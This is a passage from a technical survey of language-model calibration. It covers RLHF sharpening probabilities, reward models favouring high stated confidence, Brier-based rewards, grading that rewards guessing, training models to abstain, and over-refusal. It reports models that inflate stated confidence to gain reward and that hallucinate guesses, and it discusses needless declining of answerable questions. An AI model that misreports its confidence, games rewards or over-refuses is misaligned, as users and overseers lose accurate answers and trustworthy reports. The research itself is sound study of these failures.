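$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

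Now suppose that the reward is higher for answers the reference model already finds likely, so that $r(y) = a\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ plus a constant, with a > 0. The exponential then becomes another power of the reference probability:

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+a/\beta}$$

We can expect something like this for two reasons. Answers with higher probability are more often right, and people usually prefer right answers. Developers also typically build the reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned language model, so it may well give higher rewards to the answers that the language model makes more probable. The exact logarithmic form is a simplifying assumption, and real rewards will follow it only roughly.

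If a/β is 1.5, RLHF raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperature scaling does the reverse, because dividing the logits by T is the same as raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling.

| Answer | Reference model | After RLHF | After RLHF, with T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

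If the reference model was calibrated, the first answer is right 60% of the time on questions like this. The RLHF model chooses the same answer and is still right 60% of the time, but its confidence is now 84%. In this simple case, RLHF has exaggerated the original probabilities without destroying the information in them.

A single temperature can restore calibration only if RLHF sharpened the model's probabilities by the same power on every kind of question. If it sharpened trivia answers by a power of 2.5 and left mathematics answers unchanged, a temperature of 2.5 would correct the trivia answers but make the model underconfident on mathematics.

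Temperature scaling also fails if the reward changes the order of the answers. Suppose the third answer sounds more helpful, and its reward multiplies its probability by 12 before normalization. The three probabilities become 0.29, 0.14 and 0.57. Temperature scaling never changes the order, so it can't make the first answer the most probable again.

The power 1 + a/β grows as the penalty gets weaker. With almost no penalty, nearly all the probability goes to the top answer, whether its original probability was 60% or 99%. Any remaining difference between these two cases may be too small to use.

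### Reward models and stated confidence

Temperature scaling corrects token probabilities, which a user who reads "I'm 90% sure" never sees. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied whether preference fine-tuning also inflates the confidence that models state in their answers.

In an initial experiment, two open models answered commonsense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10, both before and after preference fine-tuning. One was fine-tuned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO). Their ratings were spread out before fine-tuning, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards.

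The researchers then looked for the cause in the reward models. They used a standard test in which each question has a better and a worse response, and added a random confidence rating to each response. In one comparison, the two responses were identical except for this rating. The reward models consistently scored the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) higher than the one with low confidence (0 to 3), even when the response was the worse of its original pair.

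Every reward model the researchers tested had this bias to some degree. The bias weakened but persisted when they removed the instructions explaining the rating scale. When they gave the better response a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the models chose the worse response much more often than without ratings.

Data for training reward models rarely contain confidence ratings, so these models' bias toward high stated confidence probably comes from something more general, such as annotators' dislike of hedged answers. A language model trained with such a reward model can get a higher reward by stating high confidence, even when its answer is bad.

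Leng's group tried two remedies. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on better responses, and the reverse on worse ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It first removes the stated confidence from the response and obtains a score $\hat r$ for the rest. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

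where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the average is 1 and a response scores 2, stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 2.8, while stating 10% lowers it to 1.2. For a response that scores 0, stating 90% lowers the reward to −0.8 and stating 10% raises it to 0.8.

The table gives the ECE of stated confidence for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. In the ordinary RLHF run, none of the training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. The next run used the same reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn prompts asked for this.

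| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Professional exams | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
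| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Ordinary RLHF lowered ECE on four of these six tests, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it made calibration worse. Accuracy rose on all four, and a model that always states high confidence becomes better calibrated by being right more often. When the model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, for example, ordinary RLHF lowered ECE by 18 percentage points and raised accuracy by 19, but AUROC stayed close to chance, at 0.52.

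The run with confidence prompts is a better test of the explanation, because a reward model can reward high stated confidence only if the language model's answers include confidence levels during training. In that run, ECE was higher than before RLHF on five of the six tests. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six, so stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

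Both remedies reduced ECE on every test, with little change in accuracy. They did much less to improve discrimination, and AUROC remained between 0.49 and 0.61. On TruthfulQA, PPO-M's improvement came partly from the model's most common confidence rating dropping from 10 to 9, which brings average confidence closer to accuracy but doesn't help anyone identify the wrong answers.

An adapted version of DPO did better on discrimination, raising Mistral-7B's AUROC on SciQ from 0.58 to 0.72. It also reduced the model's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.291 to 0.104.

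One weakness of PPO-C is that its adjustment is not a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% for any response expected to score above average and 0% for any expected to score below.

Neither remedy uses an answer key. This makes both practical for open-ended tasks, but it also ties confidence to what the reward model or the annotators prefer. Whether a response is better or worse than its rival doesn't determine whether it is correct, so the distinction that Kadavath's group drew between the truth and what humans say applies here too.

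### Repairing a model after preference fine-tuning

Developers often have only the finished chat model and cannot repeat its RLHF. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to repair calibration in this situation. They attribute the miscalibration to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that reflected their preferences would put 70% of the probability for the pair on the first response, but preference fine-tuning tends to push that share much higher. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter even when that answer is wrong. Their main experiments show this overconfidence but do not isolate preference collapse as the cause.

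In their repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, they trained each chat model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions to increase the probability of the correct letter. The loss was the negative logarithm of that probability, which is a proper scoring rule, so a model that makes many mistakes can lower its loss by becoming less certain. They tested four open chat models, three of which had been trained with DPO. The familiar questions in the table come from the same three datasets as the training questions, and the new ones come from a fourth.

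| Model | Familiar: original ECE | Familiar: temperature scaling | Familiar: fine-tuning | New: original ECE | New: temperature scaling | New: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

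On familiar questions, fine-tuning always beat temperature scaling. The gap was largest for the Llama model, which still had an ECE of 0.113 after scaling with the best single temperature. That would make sense if preference fine-tuning had distorted the model's confidence more on some questions than on others. On new questions the results were closer, and temperature scaling did slightly better for two of the four models. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy a little, and in direct comparisons GPT-4 chose the recalibrated models' responses about as often as the originals'.

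Xiao's group also tried a more aggressive method, training the models on the wording of the questions as well as the answers. The Llama model's accuracy on familiar questions rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. On new questions its accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, so most of the gain was specific to the training datasets.

In another run, the researchers trained on the calibration penalty alone. The resulting model guessed at random among the four options, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero. This model is an extreme version of Model B in the first section.

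The method needs questions with known answers, and Xiao's group tested it only on multiple choice. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model to correct the fine-tuned model's confidence, without changing any parameters. This is appealing if fine-tuning has mainly exaggerated confidence levels that the base model had right. The paper also warns that better calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

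### Rewarding accurate confidence

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, as described in the first section. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns as little as a mistake, so the model always does better by guessing. (Many benchmarks reward guessing in the same way.)

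*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the reward that Wang's group later used. It is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness minus a Brier term, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome.

One might worry that such a reward would encourage a model to give obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence, since it would then be perfectly calibrated. The average reward shows why this does not happen. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

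$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is smallest when q = p, so stating the true probability maximizes the expected reward for a given answer. That reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. The best strategy is therefore to give the most likely answer and state an accurate confidence in it.

Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. The logarithmic score adds log q to the reward when the answer is right and log(1 − q) when it is wrong. It also makes accurate confidence the best report for any given answer, but the expected reward then becomes

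$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier term | Expected reward with logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic term, an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns more on average than an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, because the penalty for uncertainty outweighs the bonus for correctness. An answer needs about a 65% chance of being right to earn more than the one that is certain to be wrong. A larger bonus would lower that threshold but never to zero, because the penalty rises infinitely steeply as the chance of being right moves away from zero. Damani's group proved that the approach works for any bounded proper scoring rule, as long as the bonus for correctness is large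 enough.

### Results on reasoning models

To test the new reward, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, to reason before answering questions from HotpotQA. These questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs to vary the amount of uncertainty. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and six other datasets of trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

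| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six others | AUROC, six others | ECE, six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

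After training with the ordinary correctness reward, the model's results on HotpotQA were what one would expect if it stated 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, and its ECE, though down from 0.53, was 0.37, exactly the share of its answers that were wrong. The other six datasets showed the same pattern, with 46% of answers wrong and an ECE of 0.46. Accuracy had barely changed on those datasets, so no gain in accuracy masked the increase in overconfidence.

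The training run had no penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the earlier derivation, only that penalty limited how extreme the probabilities could become. The model's token probabilities were also badly inflated, with an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, but their AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of any method there. The model had therefore kept information about which answers were likely to be right, but its written confidence did not reflect it.

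The Brier reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A second large model trained to predict errors did nearly as well, but it had to be trained and run separately, and it was worse at discrimination on the other datasets. Even with the Brier reward, ECE on those datasets was 0.21, seven times its value on HotpotQA.

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They trained the released model, rather than a base model, on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, including trivia and reading. The last row adds the preliminary fine-tuning stage described in the previous section.

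| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 59.3% | 34.4% | 45.4% | 46.9% |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 31.5% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 65.3% | 14.5% | 44.0% | 31.2% |
| Fine-tuning on confidence, then correctness and Brier reward | 67.2% | 8.6% | 45.7% | 18.2% |

Training on correctness alone again lowered ECE slightly on the subject it covered and raised it elsewhere. The two studies agree, so the finding is fairly solid, at least for models of this size. A developer who checked calibration only on mathematics would conclude that training had helped, while users asking about other subjects would get a more overconfident model.

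The comparison also shows that the choice of reward matters less when the fine-tuning stage comes first. When Wang's group started from the released model, the five reinforcement learning methods they tried had an ECE of between 24% and 48% on the other benchmarks, and the worst was no better than the released model itself. With the fine-tuning stage first, all five were between 17% and 19%. Fine-tuning on confidence without reinforcement learning was less effective. It reduced ECE on those benchmarks to 25.5%, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

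The fine-tuning stage also made average confidence track task difficulty more closely. With the Brier reward, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.73 across the eight other benchmarks and from 0.77 to 0.96 on the mathematics benchmarks.

Rewards can therefore undo much of the overconfidence that training introduces, but they work least well on unfamiliar kinds of question, which were the main concern of Amodei's group. Outside mathematics, the lowest ECE that any of Wang's methods reached was 17%.

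## Teaching models to decline instead of guessing

Safety researchers wanted calibrated models because calibration makes mistakes easier to catch. Yet Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that even if every sentence in its training text was true, a calibrated base model has to produce a certain rate of *hallucinations*, which are plausible false statements presented as fact.

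The two claims don't really conflict, because the theorem is about a different kind of calibration. A model can also avoid the theorem's result by saying "I don't know" when it is unsure, but getting models to do that at the right times is harder.

### Why a calibrated base model makes things up

The theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. A model cannot work these out the way it can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere.

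Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. So if we drew one more statement from the same source, there should also be about a 20% chance that it gives a birthday the text doesn't include. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

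A base model learns to write text like its training text. About 20% of the birthday statements it writes should therefore concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess these dates, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong. So about 20% of its birthday statements will be false. The general result has the form

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

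The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as false possibilities outnumber true ones.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, and that no unseen possibility is much more likely than the rest. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real text, which often has several facts per document, might allow lower hallucination rates. They also find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times. The proof therefore doesn't explain made-up books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, since most real publications are mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent titles because they lack the capacity to store so many real ones.

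In this theorem, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability are, on average, that common in real text. The rest of the literature compares a model's confidence in an answer with its chance of being right. Birthdays show the difference. If a person is absent from its training data, a model should give each date a probability of about 0.27%. If it then names a date, it will be right about 0.27% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated even though the date is almost certainly wrong. The hallucination happens because the model names a date despite its low confidence, whereas a classifier with a reject option would have declined to answer.

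A model that says "I don't know" in such cases avoids stating false birthdays, and its confidence in its answers can stay calibrated. The only loss is that its output is less like the training text, where people state birthdays and rarely mention not knowing them. This increases the miscalibration term in the inequality. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, works through the extreme case of a model that always says "I don't know." Such a model never hallucinates, and its miscalibration is close to 1, so the inequality still holds.

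Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. They expected later training to reduce it at the cost of calibration, and pointed to OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after fine-tuning. But as they noted, those plots show confidence in multiple-choice answers, which is a different kind of calibration from the one in their result. A model can decline more often without losing that kind.

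### How grading rewards guessing

Developers have spent years fine-tuning models to be more truthful, yet chat models still guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The 2025 paper first extends the theory to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It treats any language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a cutoff. The test set is half valid statements and half random errors. If the classifier gets a share e of them wrong, then for the model's own statements

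$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2e \;-\; \frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of false ones}} \;-\; \delta$$

For the birthdays of unseen people, no classifier can do better than chance, so e is about ½ and the bound is close to 100%. The inequality also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

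The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cutoff. It is the difference between how often the model's own statements have a probability above the cutoff and how often statements from the training text do. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could lower its training loss by multiplying all the probabilities above the cutoff by a constant. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than a low expected calibration error, which involves every level of confidence.

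In the second half of the paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive fine-tuning because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks, like the usual reward for reasoning models, grade answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess scores better on average than declining. They found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked.

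Their remedy is to take points away for errors. The size of the penalty sets the confidence needed to answer, as the discussion of OpenAI's Model Spec showed, so they choose the threshold t first and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

$$p \;-\; (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t:

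| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at p = 40% | At p = 60% | At p = 80% | At p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.)

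Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, for instance in earlier versions of the SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose applying these penalties to the main benchmarks that developers compete on, since a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence. They would state the confidence threshold for answering in every question's instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bolder one under others. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust to it and score best under all of them.

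A model is *behaviorally calibrated* if it answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and declines otherwise. A tester can check this by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence. The model still needs accurate confidence, not just a good ranking of its answers. If it is told to answer only above 75%, it has to identify which of its answers have a better than 75% chance of being right.

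Results from OpenAI's models show how much ordinary grading can hide. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, and the other rows are derived from them.

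| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini's accuracy was slightly higher, but for every 100 questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model and got only two more right. The newer model was still right less than half the time when it answered, so under any of these penalties it would have scored higher by declining every question. Neither model had been told about a penalty, so this comparison does not test behavioral calibration.

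### The Nature version and objections

In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical". The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), proves the same bound for rare facts in its supplement and adds an experiment.

According to OpenAI's *Reproducing the experiments* instructions, the researchers put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored the answers with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In one condition the prompt stated the scoring rule (an "open rubric"), and in the other it contained only the question. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers twice, and the system replies "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. This should work well on facts like birthdays the model hasn't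 seen, since two random dates rarely match, but it won't catch a misconception that the model repeats every time.

Horokh and Rizzo report that the double check reduced hallucinations in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the models declined more often, and the double check raised their scores.

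The experiment shows that current models respond to a stated penalty, and that whether a safeguard looks like an improvement can depend on the grading rule. It does not show that the models decline the right questions, because a model could decline more often whenever a prompt mentions penalties, even if it is poor at identifying which of its answers are doubtful.

One objection is that people disagree about what counts as a hallucination, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025), a news report on the preprint, noted. Kalai and Vempala had made the same point, and chose an idealized setting with clear-cut facts for that reason. Their results are therefore most convincing for short questions with one right answer. Under the 2025 definition, a biography with 30 claims counts as an error whether it has one false date or 20.

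It is also unclear how much benchmarks contribute to hallucinations. Benchmarks do not train models, and OpenAI's post says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers build models to do well on leaderboards, which is plausible, but neither the theory nor the SimpleQA experiment measures this effect. The argument is stronger for rewards used in training, since the usual correctness reward left the model in Damani's study badly overconfident.

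A penalty for wrong answers also helps only to the extent that the model's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate. Suppose a model estimates that chance at 95% when the true figure is 60%. With a penalty of 9, it will answer because its estimate implies an average gain of half a point, but it will lose three points on average. The overconfidence found in the studies of stated confidence would therefore undermine this scheme, at least in models where the same process determines both whether they answer and how much confidence they state.

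Finally, a single penalty treats all errors alike. Horokh and Rizzo point out that getting an elevator's capacity wrong is worse than failing to explain an acronym. Even the same fact can matter more in some settings than in others, as when a hospital uses a patient's birthday to check that it has the right treatment. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but they think penalties matched to real harm would be impractical and prefer a stated threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

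### Training a model to decline

The earliest methods first identified the questions a model got wrong. R-Tuning (2023) compared a model's answers with an answer key, then fine-tuned the model to express certainty on the questions it had answered correctly and uncertainty on the rest. *Alignment for Honesty*, from the same year, trained models to decline questions they usually got wrong. It also measured how often a trained model declined questions it had previously answered correctly, a side effect of the training.

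Labels like these describe one model at one time, so some of the "I don't know" labels will be out of date if the developer later trains the model on new facts. The model may also learn to decline questions that look difficult instead of ones it cannot answer, as the small encoder in Seo's study could have done.

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by basing rewards on the model's current behaviour. The recent TruthRL, for example, gives different rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. However, training can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model already says it sometimes. Wang's group found the same obstacle with low confidence scores, which models almost never wrote.

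Another option is to leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026). Their scoring rule gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". This is Kalai's rule multiplied by 1 − t, so it has the same threshold, but an error never loses more than one point. At t = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

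The first approach used reinforcement learning to train the model to either answer or write "IDK". Four versions, each run three times, differed in how training compared sampled responses, how many thresholds the model practised on each question, and whether the reward followed the threshold in the prompt. Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the main tests used 0.65 and 0.85, so a model could not succeed by memorizing how to behave at particular thresholds.

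The second approach kept the original model's answers and estimated the chance that each was right. The simpler filter used the model's P(True) for each answer, calibrated on 500 graded trivia questions. The other, called a selector, was a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 graded answers to tell right answers from wrong ones. Both filters released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold.

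None of the changes to reinforcement learning brought consistent gains. The selector did clearly better than the simple filter on 2,000 new trivia questions, averaged over the two thresholds:

| TriviaQA | Calibrated P(True) filter | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Wrong, among questions answered | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | about 16 | about 26 |
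| Wrong answers per 100 questions | about 5 | about 4 |

The selector released about ten more right answers per 100 questions than the simple filter, without releasing more wrong ones, because it was better at telling them apart. Moving the simple filter's threshold could only have traded withheld right answers for released wrong ones, or the reverse.

Terven and colleagues themselves say that the comparison between the two approaches is not fair. The reinforcement learning runs used 504 questions, while the selector used 2,000. The runs also started without supervised fine-tuning, which Wang's group found very useful for confidence. A company with far more computing power might get a different result.

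The selector also generalized poorly. On 500 questions from a second collection, NQ-Open, it beat the simple filter but scored below zero, so declining every question would have been better. The researchers had calibrated it on trivia and did not recalibrate it for the new questions. The threshold was accurate enough to be useful only on the kind of question used to set it, as one would expect from earlier work on distribution shift.

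### What happens inside the model

A model may guess because it has no sign that it should decline, or because it has one but something else outweighs it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for evidence of the second explanation in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers used questions that a model should not answer. Some had no known answer, some came with a paragraph that did not contain the answer (from the 2018 SQuAD dataset), and some required several documents, one of which was missing. Just before the model began its reply, the researchers compared the raw score of the most likely token that would begin an expression of doubt, such as "I don't know", with that of the most likely other token. The difference, which they call the commit-abstain margin, correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer.

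The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Still, it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The share ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

To find the source of the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each MLP sublayer, the two main kinds of component in these networks. They tuned all the gates together so that the model would favour answering answerable questions and declining the rest. Then they pushed every gate towards open and, in a separate run, towards closed. The gates on components that mattered resisted the push, and a median of 5.2% of components did so.

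In all ten models, the components that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers and those that favoured declining in later ones, where they were often too weak to reverse the decision. When the researchers strengthened the components for answering tenfold, the models wrongly declined almost no questions, but strengthening the components for declining, even a thousandfold, barely reduced the number of questions they wrongly answered. Making a model more cautious may therefore take more than strengthening the components that favour declining.

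The researchers had more success with a small network that used the activity of these components to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own margin. It also cut refusals of answerable questions by a factor of 2.5, and it worked on benchmarks it had not been trained on.

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control, meaning that the model has the relevant information but does not act on it. Their evidence supports this more strongly for unanswerable questions than for ordinary ignorance. Every model should decline when a paragraph lacks the answer or nobody knows it, but whether a model should give someone's birthday depends on what that model has learned. Kamath's group found in 2020 that skill at recognizing one of these cases barely carried over to the other, and the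 September study did not test whether its small network would detect a fact that the model recalled incorrectly but with confidence.

### Measuring abstention and excessive caution

AbstentionBench (2025) tests whether models decline questions they should not answer, for reasons such as missing information or a false premise. The version in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, has 39,558 questions, and a faster option uses 2,104 by taking at most 100 from each source dataset. The benchmark's subtitle is "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions". According to Nguyen's group, large evaluations of this type show that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem.

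*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, instead tests models on factual questions that do have answers, in a range of fields. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, counts right answers minus wrong ones on a scale from −100 to 100, and declining scores 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Anthropic also used a +1, −1, 0 rule in a 2026 evaluation, according to Horokh and Rizzo.

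Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and hallucination rate as separate figures, which can rank models in opposite orders. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. For the SimpleQA results above, this would be 26/78, or 33%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75/76, or 99%, for o4-mini.

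In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. By June, Artificial Analysis had a new leader on hallucination, MiniCPM5-1B, with a rate of 1%. (The strongest models of late 2026 came out after both lists.)

MiniCPM5-1B is tiny by current standards, but its hallucination rate is 1%. The rate doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right, so a model that declined everything would have a rate of zero. OpenAI's blog post explains that a small model can do well on this measure because, if it knows no Māori, for example, it can safely decline every question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to work out which answers to trust. A low hallucination rate is therefore useful only alongside the number of correct answers.

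Other testers want to prevent abstention. In *SimpleQA Verified*, which uses a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, Epoch AI tells models that they are playing a guessing game and that "There's no penalty for being wrong". This is reasonable for measuring a model's knowledge, because a cautious model would otherwise lose points on questions it could have answered. It also follows half of Kalai's advice by stating the scoring rule openly, with a threshold of zero. But a high score doesn't show whether the model would decline when errors have serious consequences.

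Running the same questions with and without a prompt like Epoch's would roughly measure *over-refusal*, which here means declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. (The term more often refers to refusing harmless requests because they seem dangerous.) Most hallucination figures do not count these lost correct answers, although losing them is the main drawback of teaching a model to decline.

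How much over-refusal is acceptable depends on the threshold. Under the scoring rule that Terven's group used, the average score per question is

$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy on answered questions} - t)$$

where coverage is the share of questions answered. Suppose a model could answer 100 questions and would get 80 of them right, but cannot tell which. With t = 0.5, answering them all is clearly worthwhile. With t = 0.9, it should decline them all, and its user loses 80 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. That may be sensible for drug doses, but it would make a general-purpose assistant very frustrating.

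With better discrimination between right and wrong answers, a model withholds fewer right ones at any threshold, as happened with the selector on trivia. If the model could identify 60 of those 100 answers as almost certainly right, it could give them even at t = 0.9 and decline only the other 40, half of which would be wrong.

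## Measuring confidence in free text and in sequences of actions

Every rule for declining in the previous section compares the chance that the answer is right with a threshold. A classifier always has a number for this chance because its labels exclude each other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. A language model instead spreads its probability over wordings, many of which mean the same thing, as Jiang's group had found.

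Kuhn and colleagues wanted a measure of uncertainty that would work on free-form answers, and they gave safety as a reason. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for the view that measuring uncertainty reliably is a key problem in building safer AI. In this case, at least, language model researchers explicitly took up the argument from the classifier era.

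### Semantic entropy

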